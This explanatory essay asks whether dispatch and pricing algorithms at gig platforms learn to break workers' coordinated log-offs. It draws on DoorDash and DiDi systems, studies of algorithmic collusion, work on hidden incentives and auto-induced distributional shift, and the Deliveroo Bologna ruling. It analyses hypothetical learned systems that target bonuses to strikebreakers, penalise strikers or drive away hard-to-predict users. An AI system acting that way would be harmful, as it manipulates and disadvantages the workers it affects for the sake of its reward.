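# Do dispatch algorithms learn to undermine strikes by platform workers?

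## How dispatch apps assign work, and what a coordinated log-off changes

Ride-hailing and delivery companies such as Uber and DoorDash manage their workers largely through software. One program offers each job to a particular driver or courier, and linked tools set the pay and award bonuses. Together these make up the dispatch system. Workers can usually decline an offer or go offline when they like, so they can strike through a coordinated log-off, in which they go offline or refuse jobs together to win concessions from the platform.

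Such actions are common and often small. Drivers for Takealot, a South African online retailer, switched off their apps in Pretoria on 9 October 2026 (Thorne, *Takealot delivery drivers switch off apps in Pretoria*, 2026). Talks had failed after nearly six months over fuel costs and a rate of R27.50 a parcel, which the drivers say had not changed in more than four years. Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026) describes a two-hour stoppage by hundreds of app workers across Mexico in May 2026 over pay, unjustified deactivations and the lack of a collective agreement.

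During a coordinated log-off, the software keeps assigning and pricing jobs for whoever is still online. Some of what it does may weaken the log-off, even if nobody at the company designed it to. To judge whether and how this happens, we need to know which decisions the software makes.

### One order, from request to drop-off

When a customer orders dinner through DoorDash at seven on a Friday, the company may have decided days earlier whether to pay couriers in that part of town extra for each delivery they accept during the dinner rush. DoorDash's *Peak Pay* sets out the terms of this bonus. Feng, Liao and Xie (2026) explain in *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* how the company sets the amount. Models forecast demand and courier hours for nearly half a million combinations of area and time, and estimate how many extra hours each bonus level would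 bring in. An optimiser then picks the bonus levels that give the shortest deliveries within a fixed budget. In the same step, it picks how often one courier should carry several orders at once, a practice called batching.

When an order comes in, the software lists possible offers, as Weinstein (2021) describes in *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem*. The list covers nearby couriers who are idle or about to finish a job, and other orders that could be delivered with this one. Prediction models then estimate when the food will be ready, how long the trip and parking will take, and how likely each courier is to accept. The optimiser scores the offers, weighing the courier's time against the customer's wait, and chooses a courier. It may hold the order for a few minutes if a better-placed courier will soon be free.

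That courier's phone now shows an offer with a price. According to DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works*, base pay runs from $2 to $10 or more and is higher for jobs that take longer, go further or are less popular with couriers. Promotions add to base pay. They include peak pay and bonuses for completing a certain number of deliveries in a set time or accepting several offers in a row, and they can differ between two couriers in the same town. If the courier declines, the software looks for another.

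After the drop-off, the job goes into the courier's record. DoorDash tracks the acceptance rate (the share of offers a courier accepts) and the completion rate (the share of accepted jobs the courier finishes). Under DoorDash's published access policy, a courier with a low completion rate can lose the account. Both rates also feed a composite score, the *Overall Dasher Rating*, which DoorDash builds from six factors, including the number of orders in the last 30 days. Couriers with the top status get priority on all offers, so a courier's past record affects who gets later orders.

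DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* describes an earlier, four-factor pilot in which acceptance counted for 25 points out of 100 and completion for 35. A courier needed 75 points for Platinum and 65 for Gold, so someone on 80 who lost ten points by refusing low offers would have dropped from Platinum to Gold. Couriers who take part in a log-off by refusing jobs lower their acceptance rate. Those who stay offline receive no offers, so their acceptance rate doesn't change, but their 30-day order count in the newer score falls, slightly if they are offline for one day and a good deal if they are offline for two weeks.

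### Objective, policy, reinforcement learning, horizon

Arguments about what such a system could learn often use four technical terms. The objective is the quantity that a system is built to raise or lower. For the bonus optimiser just described, the objective is delivery time, which it must lower without exceeding its budget. The policy is the rule that determines what the system does in response to what it observes. An engineer can write the policy as a fixed formula ("if fewer than ten couriers are online, add $2"), or the system can learn it from data.

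Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy by training. The system takes actions, some of them at random, and records the situation, the action and a numerical reward that measures how well things went. Training then estimates how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation, and the new policy favours the actions with the highest estimates. Live products often repeat this loop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a Facebook notification system that engineers retrained daily on the data it had just generated. DoorDash, DiDi and Lyft have all used reinforcement learning in live dispatch. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) presents DoorDash's version, which adjusts how heavily the optimiser weighs speed against batching. Its reward falls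 as deliveries get slower or take up more of the courier's time than a direct trip would.

The horizon is how far into the future the system counts the consequences of an action. Designers usually set it with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one decision later, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the system makes a decision every 20 seconds, as DoorDash's does. The weight on a future reward then halves about every 23 minutes. Ending tonight's log-off an hour early would still count for something in that sum, but any benefit from workers being too discouraged to try again next month would count for practically nothing. With the same γ and one decision a day, the weight would take 69 days to halve.

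### Why log-offs are fragile

App workers are scattered across a city, and each decides alone whether to go online, so it is harder to see who is working during a strike than it would be at a factory gate.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a courier makes $100 on an ordinary day. If a one-day log-off holds, every courier, including those who did not join, gets a raise worth $150 over the following months. Anyone who works that day makes $160 because few others are competing for orders.

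| | The others stay out | The others work |
|---|---|---|
| This courier stays out | $150 | $0 |
| This courier works | $310 | $100 |

In both columns, the courier does better by working. But if everyone works for that reason, each ends up with $100 instead of the $150 they would have had if all had stayed out. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Defection means working during a log-off that one was asked or had agreed to join, and the table shows why it tempts even people who want the log-off to succeed.

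The table assumes that one courier more or less makes no difference to the outcome. That is about right in a city with thousands of couriers, but it may be false at a single pickup hub with forty drivers, where people also know each other and will remember who worked.

When a single worker's choice does affect the result, the incentives can change. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analysed two drivers who can switch off their apps to push up the fare, then come back online to collect it. Suppose the base fare is $10 and the maximum surcharge is $5. With an average of 1.2 customers for the two drivers, their formula gives a driver whose colleague has switched off an expected $10.83 for staying online and $9 for switching off too. At 1.6 customers, switching off is slightly better ($12 against $11.88), but only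 if the other driver also does it. At 1.8, each driver gains by switching off whatever the other does. However, these drivers are offline for only a few minutes, while strikers give up a day's income.

The number of workers relative to orders matters just as much when workers refuse jobs instead of going offline. In 2019 two DoorDash couriers started #DeclineNow, a campaign to turn down every order under $7, in the belief that the app offers a refused order to the next courier for slightly more. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) model this campaign in *Decline Now*. An order starts at $4 and gains $0.25 with each refusal, so participants have to refuse it twelve times in a row before one of them will accept it on the thirteenth offer. If nine in ten idle couriers take part and the app picks among them all at random, a participant ends up with the order only about a quarter of the time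 (0.9 to the thirteenth power). Otherwise a courier outside the campaign takes it, often at a price that participants' refusals have raised.

Average earnings always go up in this model. Who gets the increase depends on how many couriers there are. With the values Sigg and colleagues chose, thirty couriers are just enough to carry all the orders. At or below that number, participants make $6 an hour more than outsiders. As the surplus of couriers grows, their advantage shrinks and then reverses, and it reverses sooner when few people take part. Sigg and colleagues advise organisers to use shifts, so that fewer couriers are online at once.

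A dispatch system can shift these incentives without anyone mentioning a strike. A bonus for couriers who are still online raises the $310 in the table. If the rating formula lowers the scores of couriers who log off, the $150 is worth less. More batching lets the remaining couriers carry more of the orders, so the company is less likely to have to concede the raise.

### What the data contain during a log-off, and what they leave out

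A coordinated log-off leaves fewer couriers online. If some strikers stay online and refuse jobs, the app offers each job to one courier after another. Orders pile up and customers wait longer. The couriers who are working are almost never idle, so utilisation (the share of online time that couriers spend on jobs) rises.

The data usually don't include the reason for these changes. The learned policy that Wu and colleagues describe uses three numbers per store: the count of outstanding deliveries, a measure of how short the area is of couriers, and the median time that couriers wait. A storm could change these numbers in much the same way as a coordinated log-off. Weinstein gives the example of rain in a place where many couriers ride motorbikes, which can lead the company to expect more refusals and late deliveries. WNYC's *Why DoorDash Drivers Are On Strike* describes a one-day action in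 which a post urged couriers to leave the DoorDash app for the day and use Uber Eats instead. DoorDash's managers could read the post, but in the company's data a courier who followed it would look very much like one who had found better offers elsewhere that day.

A coordinated log-off tends to start at an announced hour, unlike a courier shortage caused by rain. The same couriers may log off together each time, and demand may not rise as it might in bad weather. Software that keeps a history for each courier could pick up this pattern even if its data has no field marked "strike". Software that uses only totals per store has much less information to detect it.

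### Three meanings of "without being told"

People who say that an algorithm undermines strikes without being told to can mean quite different things by it.

People who say dispatch algorithms undermine strikes may mean a fixed rule with a side effect. An engineer writes a formula to reward regular attendance without thinking about strikes, and strikers lose points along with everyone else who was away. The best-known example is the shift-booking system that Deliveroo once used in Italy. Such a rule doesn't change in response to the strike, and anyone with access to the formula can work out the effect beforehand.

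The claim that dispatch algorithms learn to undermine strikes may also refer to a prediction that happens to track strikers. DoorDash's models estimate how likely each courier is to accept an offer. After some weeks of the #DeclineNow campaign, such a model would probably give participants low odds of accepting a $4 order, and the optimiser might then send those orders to couriers more likely to take them. The predictions would be accurate, but using them this way would steer work to the couriers most likely to defect from the campaign. The model was rewarded in training for accurate predictions, regardless of whether the campaign survived.

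In the strongest sense, a dispatch system learns to undermine strikes when training produces a policy because breaking log-offs earns reward. For example, a system might control bonuses and earn reward for completed trips. During several log-offs, it happens to send large bonuses early to couriers who have come back online quickly in the past. Those log-offs collapse, trips recover, and training makes the system more likely to do this the next time supply drops in the same way. The damage to the log-off is part of the reason the behaviour exists, because training would have eliminated it if the bonuses had failed to bring couriers back.

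That last case needs log-offs in the training data, or at least shortages that resemble them, and not every training set includes these. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses a simulator built from eight days of orders on Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform, that selects the active couriers at random. A policy trained only there would have no examples in its training data of workers staying away together on purpose.

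A dispatch system may have learned from ordinary busy evenings that bonuses bring couriers out, and then pay the same bonuses during a log-off. That response is learned, but the system has learned nothing about log-offs themselves. Showing a learned response to collective action would require evidence that the system treats a log-off differently from an equally large shortage with another cause, and that no person specified the difference.

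### Four explanations

Suppose couriers log off together, bonuses appear within the hour, and the following week some of those who took part get fewer offers. There are four possible explanations for events like these, and more than one can be true of the same log-off.

- Learned optimisation: log-offs lower the quantity that the system is trained to raise, so training favours whatever actions end them. The result is a learned response, which no person specified and which the company's own engineers may not have noticed.

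- Blind rules: a fixed formula treats absence during a strike like any other absence. Strikers lose rank, shifts or offers in the same way as someone who was ill or on holiday.

- Managerial decisions: people at the company find out about the log-off and choose how to respond, with bonuses, messages or deactivations. The software carries out their choice.

- Scarcity pricing: pay or fares rise automatically when few workers are available, whatever the cause. The higher pay draws some workers back online during a log-off, just as it would on a wet Friday night.

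## The view that optimisation alone is enough

On this view, software optimised for completed trips could learn to undermine a log-off because ending it brings those trips back. A company could therefore end up with software that pays workers to break a strike and passes over those who take part, even though the company only asked for more trips or lower costs.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute. A log-off that did not affect the company's metrics would put no pressure on it, and companies pay bonuses because bonuses do get workers to log on. The weak point is the assumption that if an action would raise the reward, the algorithm will learn to take it during training. That is plausible for a bonus that pays for itself within the hour, but much less obvious for one that loses money tonight and earns it back next month.

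### Bonuses for the drivers most likely to return

In a hypothetical town, 100 drivers can each make two trips an hour, and customers want 200 trips an hour. The company keeps $6 from each trip after paying the driver, so it normally keeps $1,200 an hour. If 60 drivers log off, the other 40 can make only 80 trips an hour, and the company keeps $480.

Now the system offers an extra $5 an hour, and 30 of the 60 come back. The company's gain depends on who gets the extra pay.

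| Bonus | Trips | Margin before bonuses | Cost of bonuses | Left over | Compared with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $480 | $0 | $480 | – |
| $5 to all 70 drivers online | 140 | $840 | $350 | $490 | +$10 |
| $5 to the 30 who return | 140 | $840 | $150 | $690 | +$210 |

In the second row, $200 goes to 40 drivers who never left, which cancels nearly all the benefit. A returning driver brings in $12 an hour, so the company gains from any bonus below $12 if it pays only returning drivers. If it has to pay everyone online, it starts losing money at about $5.14.

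A system could learn to target its bonuses without any data on strikes. On ordinary evenings it offers different amounts to different drivers and records who comes online. A model then estimates how much extra work each offer produces, which engineers call uplift, and an optimiser spends the budget where each dollar produces the most uplift. On the night of a log-off, the offers go to drivers who have come online for an extra $5 before, who are probably also the most likely to break the strike.

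The company may not need to predict which drivers would return for a bonus. It could offer the bonus to everyone who is offline and pay those who return. Prediction helps when some drivers would have returned anyway. If 10 of the 30 would have returned without a bonus, offering it to everyone gains the company only $90, while offering it only to the other 20 gains $140.

Published methods already do parts of this. In *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) set bonuses for each zone of a city. Their model includes "latent" drivers, who are offline or working for a competitor, and a formula for the chance that a bonus makes them available. In their simulations, bonuses raised profit most when drivers were scarce, as they would be during a log-off. They also warn that the gains must cover payments to drivers who would have worked anyway,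 like the $200 above. But each bonus applies to a whole zone, so the method could not single out the 30 returning drivers.

*A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans bonuses for Meituan riders, such as an extra reward for completing 40 deliveries in a week. The software ranks riders by expected response, groups them by recent activity, and sets each group's target just above what its members usually deliver. It then chooses the plans with the most uplift that the budget allows. A rider who is close to the weekly target has an extra reason not to strike before the week ends.

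However, not everything the method does would hurt strikers. Its targets follow recent deliveries, so riders who had just stayed out for a week would probably land in a group with an easier target. The planner also treats each group's response as having no effect on the others, which is a poor assumption during a strike, when people decide whether to work partly by watching their colleagues.

A pay rule designed only to maximise profit can even reward workers who hold out for better pay. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) describes an algorithm that makes offers attractive enough for workers to accept while avoiding what it calls overcompensation. Under such a rule, workers who accept any job would tend to be paid less than workers who refuse low-paid jobs.

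### Fewer offers after a log-off

The next mechanism requires only a forecast and an optimiser that uses it. Suppose a model predicts whether a courier will accept a job by averaging her responses to the last 100 offers, and she normally accepts 90%. If she stays online during a log-off and refuses 20 offers in a row, her predicted acceptance rate falls to 72%.

If a job is worth $6 to the company, the expected value of offering it to her drops from $5.40 to $4.32, while the expected value of offering it to a colleague who kept working stays at $5.40. She will now get the job only if she is close enough to the restaurant, relative to her colleague, to make up the $1.08 difference.

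The effect lasts because the oldest offers leave the average first. Her prediction stays at about 72% until 80 new offers have come in, and the refusals are completely cleared only after 100. If the lower prediction halves the rate at which she gets offers, her recovery takes twice as long.

Couriers who go offline instead of refusing jobs would avoid this loop. They could still suffer if the company forecasts who will be online, for example to decide whom to rely on for Friday's dinner rush, because someone who has missed two Fridays will look unreliable for the third.

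A single log-off is enough to trigger this mechanism, which makes it the most plausible of the three. It is also the least specific to strikes, since a courier who turned down 20 jobs because her bike was broken would be treated the same way. Training does not necessarily produce this effect. If strikers go back to accepting jobs as usual, the accurate forecast of their acceptance rate for next week is 90%. A model trained on enough past log-offs could learn to ignore refusals on those days, but one trained on very few would probably keep forecasting lower rates for strikers.

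### Losing money tonight to prevent a raise

If the system in the town example offers the returning drivers $20 instead of $5, the same 30 come back, at a cost of $600. The company is left with $240, compared with $480 if it had paid no bonus. Attracting more drivers would reduce this further, since each one brings in $12 and costs $20. A system that counts only the current hour's margin would never pay such a bonus.

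But the log-off might force the company to pay drivers $1 more per trip. If that raise lasts for 100 hours of normal business, it costs 200 × 100 × $1 = $20,000. Suppose the $20 bonus makes the log-off collapse early and cuts the chance of the raise by five percentage points. That saves the company $1,000 on average, leaving it $760 ahead. The bonus would break even if it cut the chance by 1.2 points.

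This compares the $20 bonus with doing nothing, but the system could also have paid $5 and gained $210. To beat the $5 bonus, the $20 bonus has to make up a $450 difference, so it must lower the chance of a raise by at least 2.25 percentage points more than the $5 bonus does.

A dispatch system could learn to use bonuses against strikes the same way it learns to set any other bonus, by trial and error. If it happens to pay large bonuses during some log-offs, and fewer pay raises follow those log-offs than others, its reward over the following weeks is higher, and training attributes part of the difference to the bonuses.

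The system receives this credit only if its horizon is long enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every 20 seconds, a permanent $1 raise starting immediately would count for about $111 in total. Five per cent of that is less than $6, so the bonus is a clear loss. With the same discount factor and one decision a day, a 100-hour raise spread over the next ten days would count for about $18,900, and the bonus pays. Whether the bonus pays therefore depends on how often the system makes decisions, which an engineer probably chose for some other reason.

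The best-documented learning dispatcher has a short horizon. DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, described it in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) and reported that it raised drivers' total income by over 1.3% in live tests. According to Rawat, its horizon is one driver's working day, with later rewards discounted within that day. A raise next week therefore has no weight in the system. Reinforcement learning only estimates what a driver's position will be worth later in the day, and a conventional matching program assigns the orders.

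To prefer breaking a log-off to settling it, a system also needs labour costs in its objective. A raise lowers the company's margin but not the number of completed trips, which it may increase by bringing more drivers out. The $20,000 therefore doesn't affect the reward of a system that is rewarded only for trips. If such a system could grant the raise itself, it might well learn to do so, because that would also end the log-off.

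Over a long horizon, the bonus also has drawbacks. If returning drivers get an extra $20 an hour, the 40 who stayed online will notice, and more of them may log off next time. A system optimising over that horizon would have to count those future log-offs too, and it might learn to offer no bonus and wait.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Economists have studied in detail whether pricing software would find a similar strategy by itself. Two competing shops can both earn more if they keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. A shop can discourage undercutting by responding with a price war, which costs money now and pays off later, much like the $20 bonus.

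Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with two simulated firms that both used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each firm chose among 15 prices and could see both firms' previous prices. That makes 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 values, one for each price in each situation. After every round the algorithm updated one value:

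Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price chosen, r is the profit that followed and s′ is the next situation. The "max" picks the best value available in s′, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The formula has no term for the other firm or what it might do.

Profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm cut its price in response, and both returned to high prices over roughly the next five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the firm that made it. When the experimenters made the algorithms short-sighted by lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain in profit shrank from over 80% to 16%.

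This is good evidence that trial and error can produce a strategy that works by changing what somebody else does later. It also supports the point about horizons. But with middling settings the algorithms took 850,000 rounds on average to settle on a strategy, which would be 97 years at one price change an hour. Most of what they learned was also about each other. When Calvano and colleagues paired each algorithm with a new opponent, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

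Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) reply in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds these strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. They add that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which they think suggests an explicit agreement. The second objection matters less for dispatch, where there is no rival algorithm to synchronise with. The first applies fully, because thousands of drivers will not repeat the same log-off 850,000 times, and they change their tactics between log-offs.

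Newer methods learn faster than Q-learning, which adjusts one value in a table at a time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a neural network that adjusts its estimates for many similar prices at once. His algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly price changes. In 36% of simulations, they punished price cuts hard enough to make the cuts unprofitable. Frick also dropped the discount factor and had the algorithms maximise long-run average profit. With a system like that, the $20,000 in the town example would count in full.

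It is less clear whether any of this happens in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing, and cites an experiment in which collusion broke down once the algorithms moved from their training environment to the market. Frick, however, points to a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years where neighbouring competitors had both adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly where only one had. That fits learned collusion, but margins don't show what the software had learned.

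Such results can also be misread. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) repeats a distinction between genuine collusion, in which punishment keeps prices high, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have never discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Observers could misread a dispatch system in the same way. A system that pays large bonuses during every log-off may have learned that they work, or it may never have tried paying less.

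### Strategies that training rarely tries

Tran and Yu (2026) studied this problem in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by training small language models to set prices through reinforcement learning. Their test resembles the forced price cut. They copied a running market, made one firm cut its price in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions.

The models learned different pricing strategies depending on their training opponent. Models that trained against copies of themselves learned to charge a fixed markup whatever their rivals did. Against a program that repeated the model's own last price, they learned to keep prices high but never to punish a rival. Against a program that regularly undercut them, they learned to match its cuts. When Tran and Yu paired each of these last models with a copy of itself, the matching made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four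 of nine training runs.

A better reply to the cheating program was a costly price war, which would have stopped it from cheating for ten rounds. In a variant where the program cheated more often, the price war would have earned 9% to 19% more than any alternative. No language model learned this reply without help, apparently because the models tried it too rarely for training to reinforce it. In each run, they chose it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a price cut.

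Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned the strategy in all four runs and used it in 30% to 58% of its own answers to a cheat. In three of those runs, it did so only in situations like those where the experimenters had forced a price war. Q-learners that tried every price also learned the strategy, in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. When they had the same amount of experience as the language models, one in 50 learned it.

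Dispatch systems often offer $5 bonuses, so they have many opportunities to learn that these bring drivers back. A $20 bonus loses money on every ordinary night. A system that has learned from ordinary nights will have nearly stopped offering it by the time a coordinated log-off happens, so it can't learn that the bonus would have been worth paying then. Engineers can remove that obstacle by deliberately testing large bonuses during log-offs, but then people have helped choose the response.

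### Short-sighted systems with long-term incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a short horizon protects against the third mechanism less well than it appears to. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will receive later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

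In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. "Cooperate" takes half a point off its current reward and adds a full point to its next one. They set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to 0, so the learner should consider only its current reward and never cooperate. Ordinary training almost always produced this result.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the learners often began to cooperate, although each was still trained to maximise only its immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher in later rounds, so the selection step copied them.

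Companies do something similar by hand when their engineers run several versions of a dispatch system, compare the results after a month and keep the best. A version that breaks log-offs may win that comparison even though it only optimises over a single day, but the gain would have to be large enough to notice. If the town is busy for eight hours a day, its normal monthly margin is $288,000. Paying the targeted $5 bonus throughout one eight-hour log-off gains $1,680, or about 0.6% of that. According to Rawat, DiDi could reliably measure gains of around one per cent. With one log-off a month, the winning version would therefore more likely have won for some other reason.

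Krueger and colleagues also built a simplified news recommender in which showing an article changes what readers like and whether they come back. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate and changed the readership faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The experimenters built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result can't show how strong it is in real life. But it suggests a version of the second mechanism in which drivers who sometimes strike get few offers and quit. The remaining drivers would be easier to predict, so the acceptance model would become more accurate.

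One attempted remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier choices. It worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the news recommender.

### Strikes are rare

The most serious objection to the third mechanism is that trial and error needs many trials. Suppose the town has ten eight-hour log-offs a year, which gives 80 hours of data. If the system tries the $20 bonus at random in one hour out of a hundred, it will try it during a log-off less than once a year on average.

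A few tries would tell a company little about whether the bonus works. If 20% of log-offs lead to a raise without the bonus and 15% with it, the five-point cut assumed earlier, the company would need about 900 log-offs with the bonus and 900 without to tell the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards. At one log-off a week, that would take about 35 years. An archive of collective action in the tech industry that Sigg and colleagues cite holds just over 500 accounts, including protests and open letters as well as strikes. The archive must miss many small stoppages, but a company would need a great many of them to reach 1,800.

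A learning system can change its behaviour without statistically significant evidence, so it could arrive at the large bonus after a few lucky log-offs and move away from it just as easily by chance.

Large companies can pool data from hundreds of cities, which would shorten the wait for enough strikes to learn from, but by less than one might expect. Drivers in many cities often strike on the same day, and if head office grants one nationwide raise, a hundred local log-offs produce only one outcome to learn from.

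Some coordinated log-offs happen often. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) quotes a report that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, switched off their apps together several times a night, waited a minute or two for the fare to surge, and then came back. Three times a night would be over a thousand log-offs a year at one airport, which is plenty for a system to learn from.

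But the system might learn the wrong lesson for a strike. The airport drivers return within minutes whatever happens, so a company saves money by ignoring the shortage and leaving the fare unchanged. If the system responded the same way to a real strike, it would withhold the bonuses that tempt strikers back to work.

The objection that strikes are too rare to learn from hardly applies to the other two mechanisms. A system can learn from any rainy Friday that an extra $5 brings drivers out, and a few dozen refusals are enough to lower a courier's predicted acceptance. The behaviours that a system could most easily learn are therefore also the least specific to strikes.

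Learning can also work in the strikers' favour. Sigg and colleagues compare their model, in which the platform follows a fixed rule, with earlier research by Hardt and others on platforms that allocate jobs using a learned model. In that research, even small groups had considerable power over the outcome because the platform's behaviour depended on data the workers supplied. If enough couriers refuse $4 orders for long enough, a system that learns from refusals may learn to offer more.

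### Simulations that come close

Simulations could help make up for the shortage of real strikes, but there appears to be no published simulation in which a learning dispatch system faces a strike. The closest work on the workers' side is Sigg and colleagues' model of a courier campaign, in which the platform does not learn.

The nearest work on the platform's side is *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks* (Parkes, 2022), which uses deep reinforcement learning to train a simulated platform that sets fees and matches buyers with sellers through shocks such as a pandemic lockdown. Sellers can leave if the fees are too high, but each decides alone and none is trying to win anything from the platform. The most effective regulation in these simulations held fees at their pre-shock level and let the platform keep choosing the matches. According to *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026), which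 presents a simulation of the same kind, the first thing such models need before they can guide real decisions is data from existing markets.

Two other simulations have some of the relevant features. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026) describes a delivery market in which riders and the platform both adapt, and riders can imitate their neighbours. However, its platform tries to balance equal incomes against productivity, an objective much more favourable to riders than maximising completed trips or minimising costs.

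In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), 500 simulated ride-hailing drivers all run on the same language model, so they often move in step. The payment rule does not count drivers who are heading to a zone on their own, so it may pay more drivers to go to a zone that is already filling up. Even so, the platform made the most profit in the setting where drivers moved most in step. The drivers crowd into the same places without agreeing to, and they never refuse work as a group.

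## The view that rules blind to the reason for absence do the harm

A rule that ignores why a courier was absent can penalise strikers even if the software has learned nothing. Some companies that let couriers book shifts keep a reliability score, based on each courier's attendance, acceptances or cancellations, to predict who will turn up. Couriers with high scores get first choice of future shifts, so a striker who loses points for a missed shift may lose later shifts too.

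Such a rule requires no data on earlier strikes, so it applies in full to the first one. It can also discourage couriers from striking at all, because those who know they will lose points for a missed shift can take that into account when a union asks them to stay at home.

The best-documented case comes from Bologna. On 16 December 2019, three unions in the Italian confederation CGIL sued Deliveroo's Italian company over the system its couriers, usually called "riders" in Italy, used to book work. The judge's order, published as Tribunale di Bologna (2021), sets out the rules and the evidence.

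### How Deliveroo's riders booked work

Deliveroo divided the country into delivery zones and the day into sessions, and it opened only as many places in each session as it expected to need. Every Monday, riders could book sessions for the following week. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00, and everyone else from 17:00. Riders who booked later could choose only from the places that were left.

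The statistics measured reliability and participation. A rider's reliability fell if they booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. The app checked the rider's location, so they had to be inside the zone to log in. Participation measured how often a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food.

Both figures covered the last 14 days worked. Riders who cancelled at least 24 hours ahead lost nothing, but the two sides disagreed about later cancellations. Deliveroo told the court that riders could cancel until the start without affecting their statistics. But it had warned riders on its website that a day cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice would count among the 14 and might lower their figures. Martino Madelli, Deliveroo's only witness, eventually accepted that a late cancellation could lower participation, though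 he thought this was uncommon. The judge, Chiara Zompì, concluded that late cancellations could hurt a rider's statistics, and noted that Deliveroo had never explained exactly how it calculated them.

### What a strike could cost a rider

The exact formula isn't public, but suppose that reliability is the share of booked sessions that a rider attended. A rider who attended all ten booked sessions on record would score 100%. If the rider had gone on strike for two of them, the score would be 80%. Everyone with a score above 80% would then rank higher, and a rider who used to book at 11:00 might have to wait until 17:00.

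A full 14-day record would normally contain more than ten sessions, so each missed session would lower reliability by less. A rider who missed two of 28 sessions would have 93% reliability. But a small drop could be enough for a rider to lose their place in a group. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, said that his reliability fell from 86% to 81% after he cancelled some weekend sessions late. This drop, together with a fall in his participation, moved him from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group.

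Prisco estimated from experience that a rider could book as many as 40 hours a week in the 11:00 group, 13 to 17 in the 15:00 group, and only one or two in the 17:00 group. A rider moved from 15:00 to 17:00 could therefore lose 11 to 16 hours of bookings a week, far more than a rider loses by striking for one evening.

These are one rider's recollections, and Madelli said only that booking early gave more choice. Riders could also log in without a booking if a zone had a free place. Madelli thought some places should always be left, but Prisco said he had never found one.

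The penalty could last for weeks, because a missed session stayed on record until 14 newer days had replaced it. That took nearly three weeks for a rider working five days a week. A rider who had dropped to the 17:00 group and could book only one day a week would need 14 weeks, unless days worked without a booking also counted.

Deliveroo ranked riders against each other, so the effect of striking on a rider's rank also depended on how many others joined. In a city with 100 riders, for example, the 15 highest-ranked can book at 11:00. If ten of those 15 strike and everyone else works, riders who worked may take all ten places. But if all 100 riders miss two of their ten sessions, everyone's reliability drops by 20 percentage points and the ranking stays the same.

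A ranking like this therefore does the most harm to strikes that few people join. It also gives workers another reason to defect, because someone who works during the strike may get better bookings for weeks afterwards.

### Deliveroo's defence

Deliveroo argued that riders were self-employed and could stay away from work whenever they liked. It said they did not have to use the booking tool, and that those who did could strike without losing points by cancelling beforehand or by logging in and refusing every order. The company added that the system helped riders as a group, because a cancelled booking left a place for someone else.

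Zompì rejected both suggestions. If strikers cancelled a day ahead, Deliveroo could replace them and the strike would achieve nothing. Italian courts accept strikes without notice for much the same reason. Riders had to travel to the delivery zone to log in, so they would have had to go to their workplace to strike.

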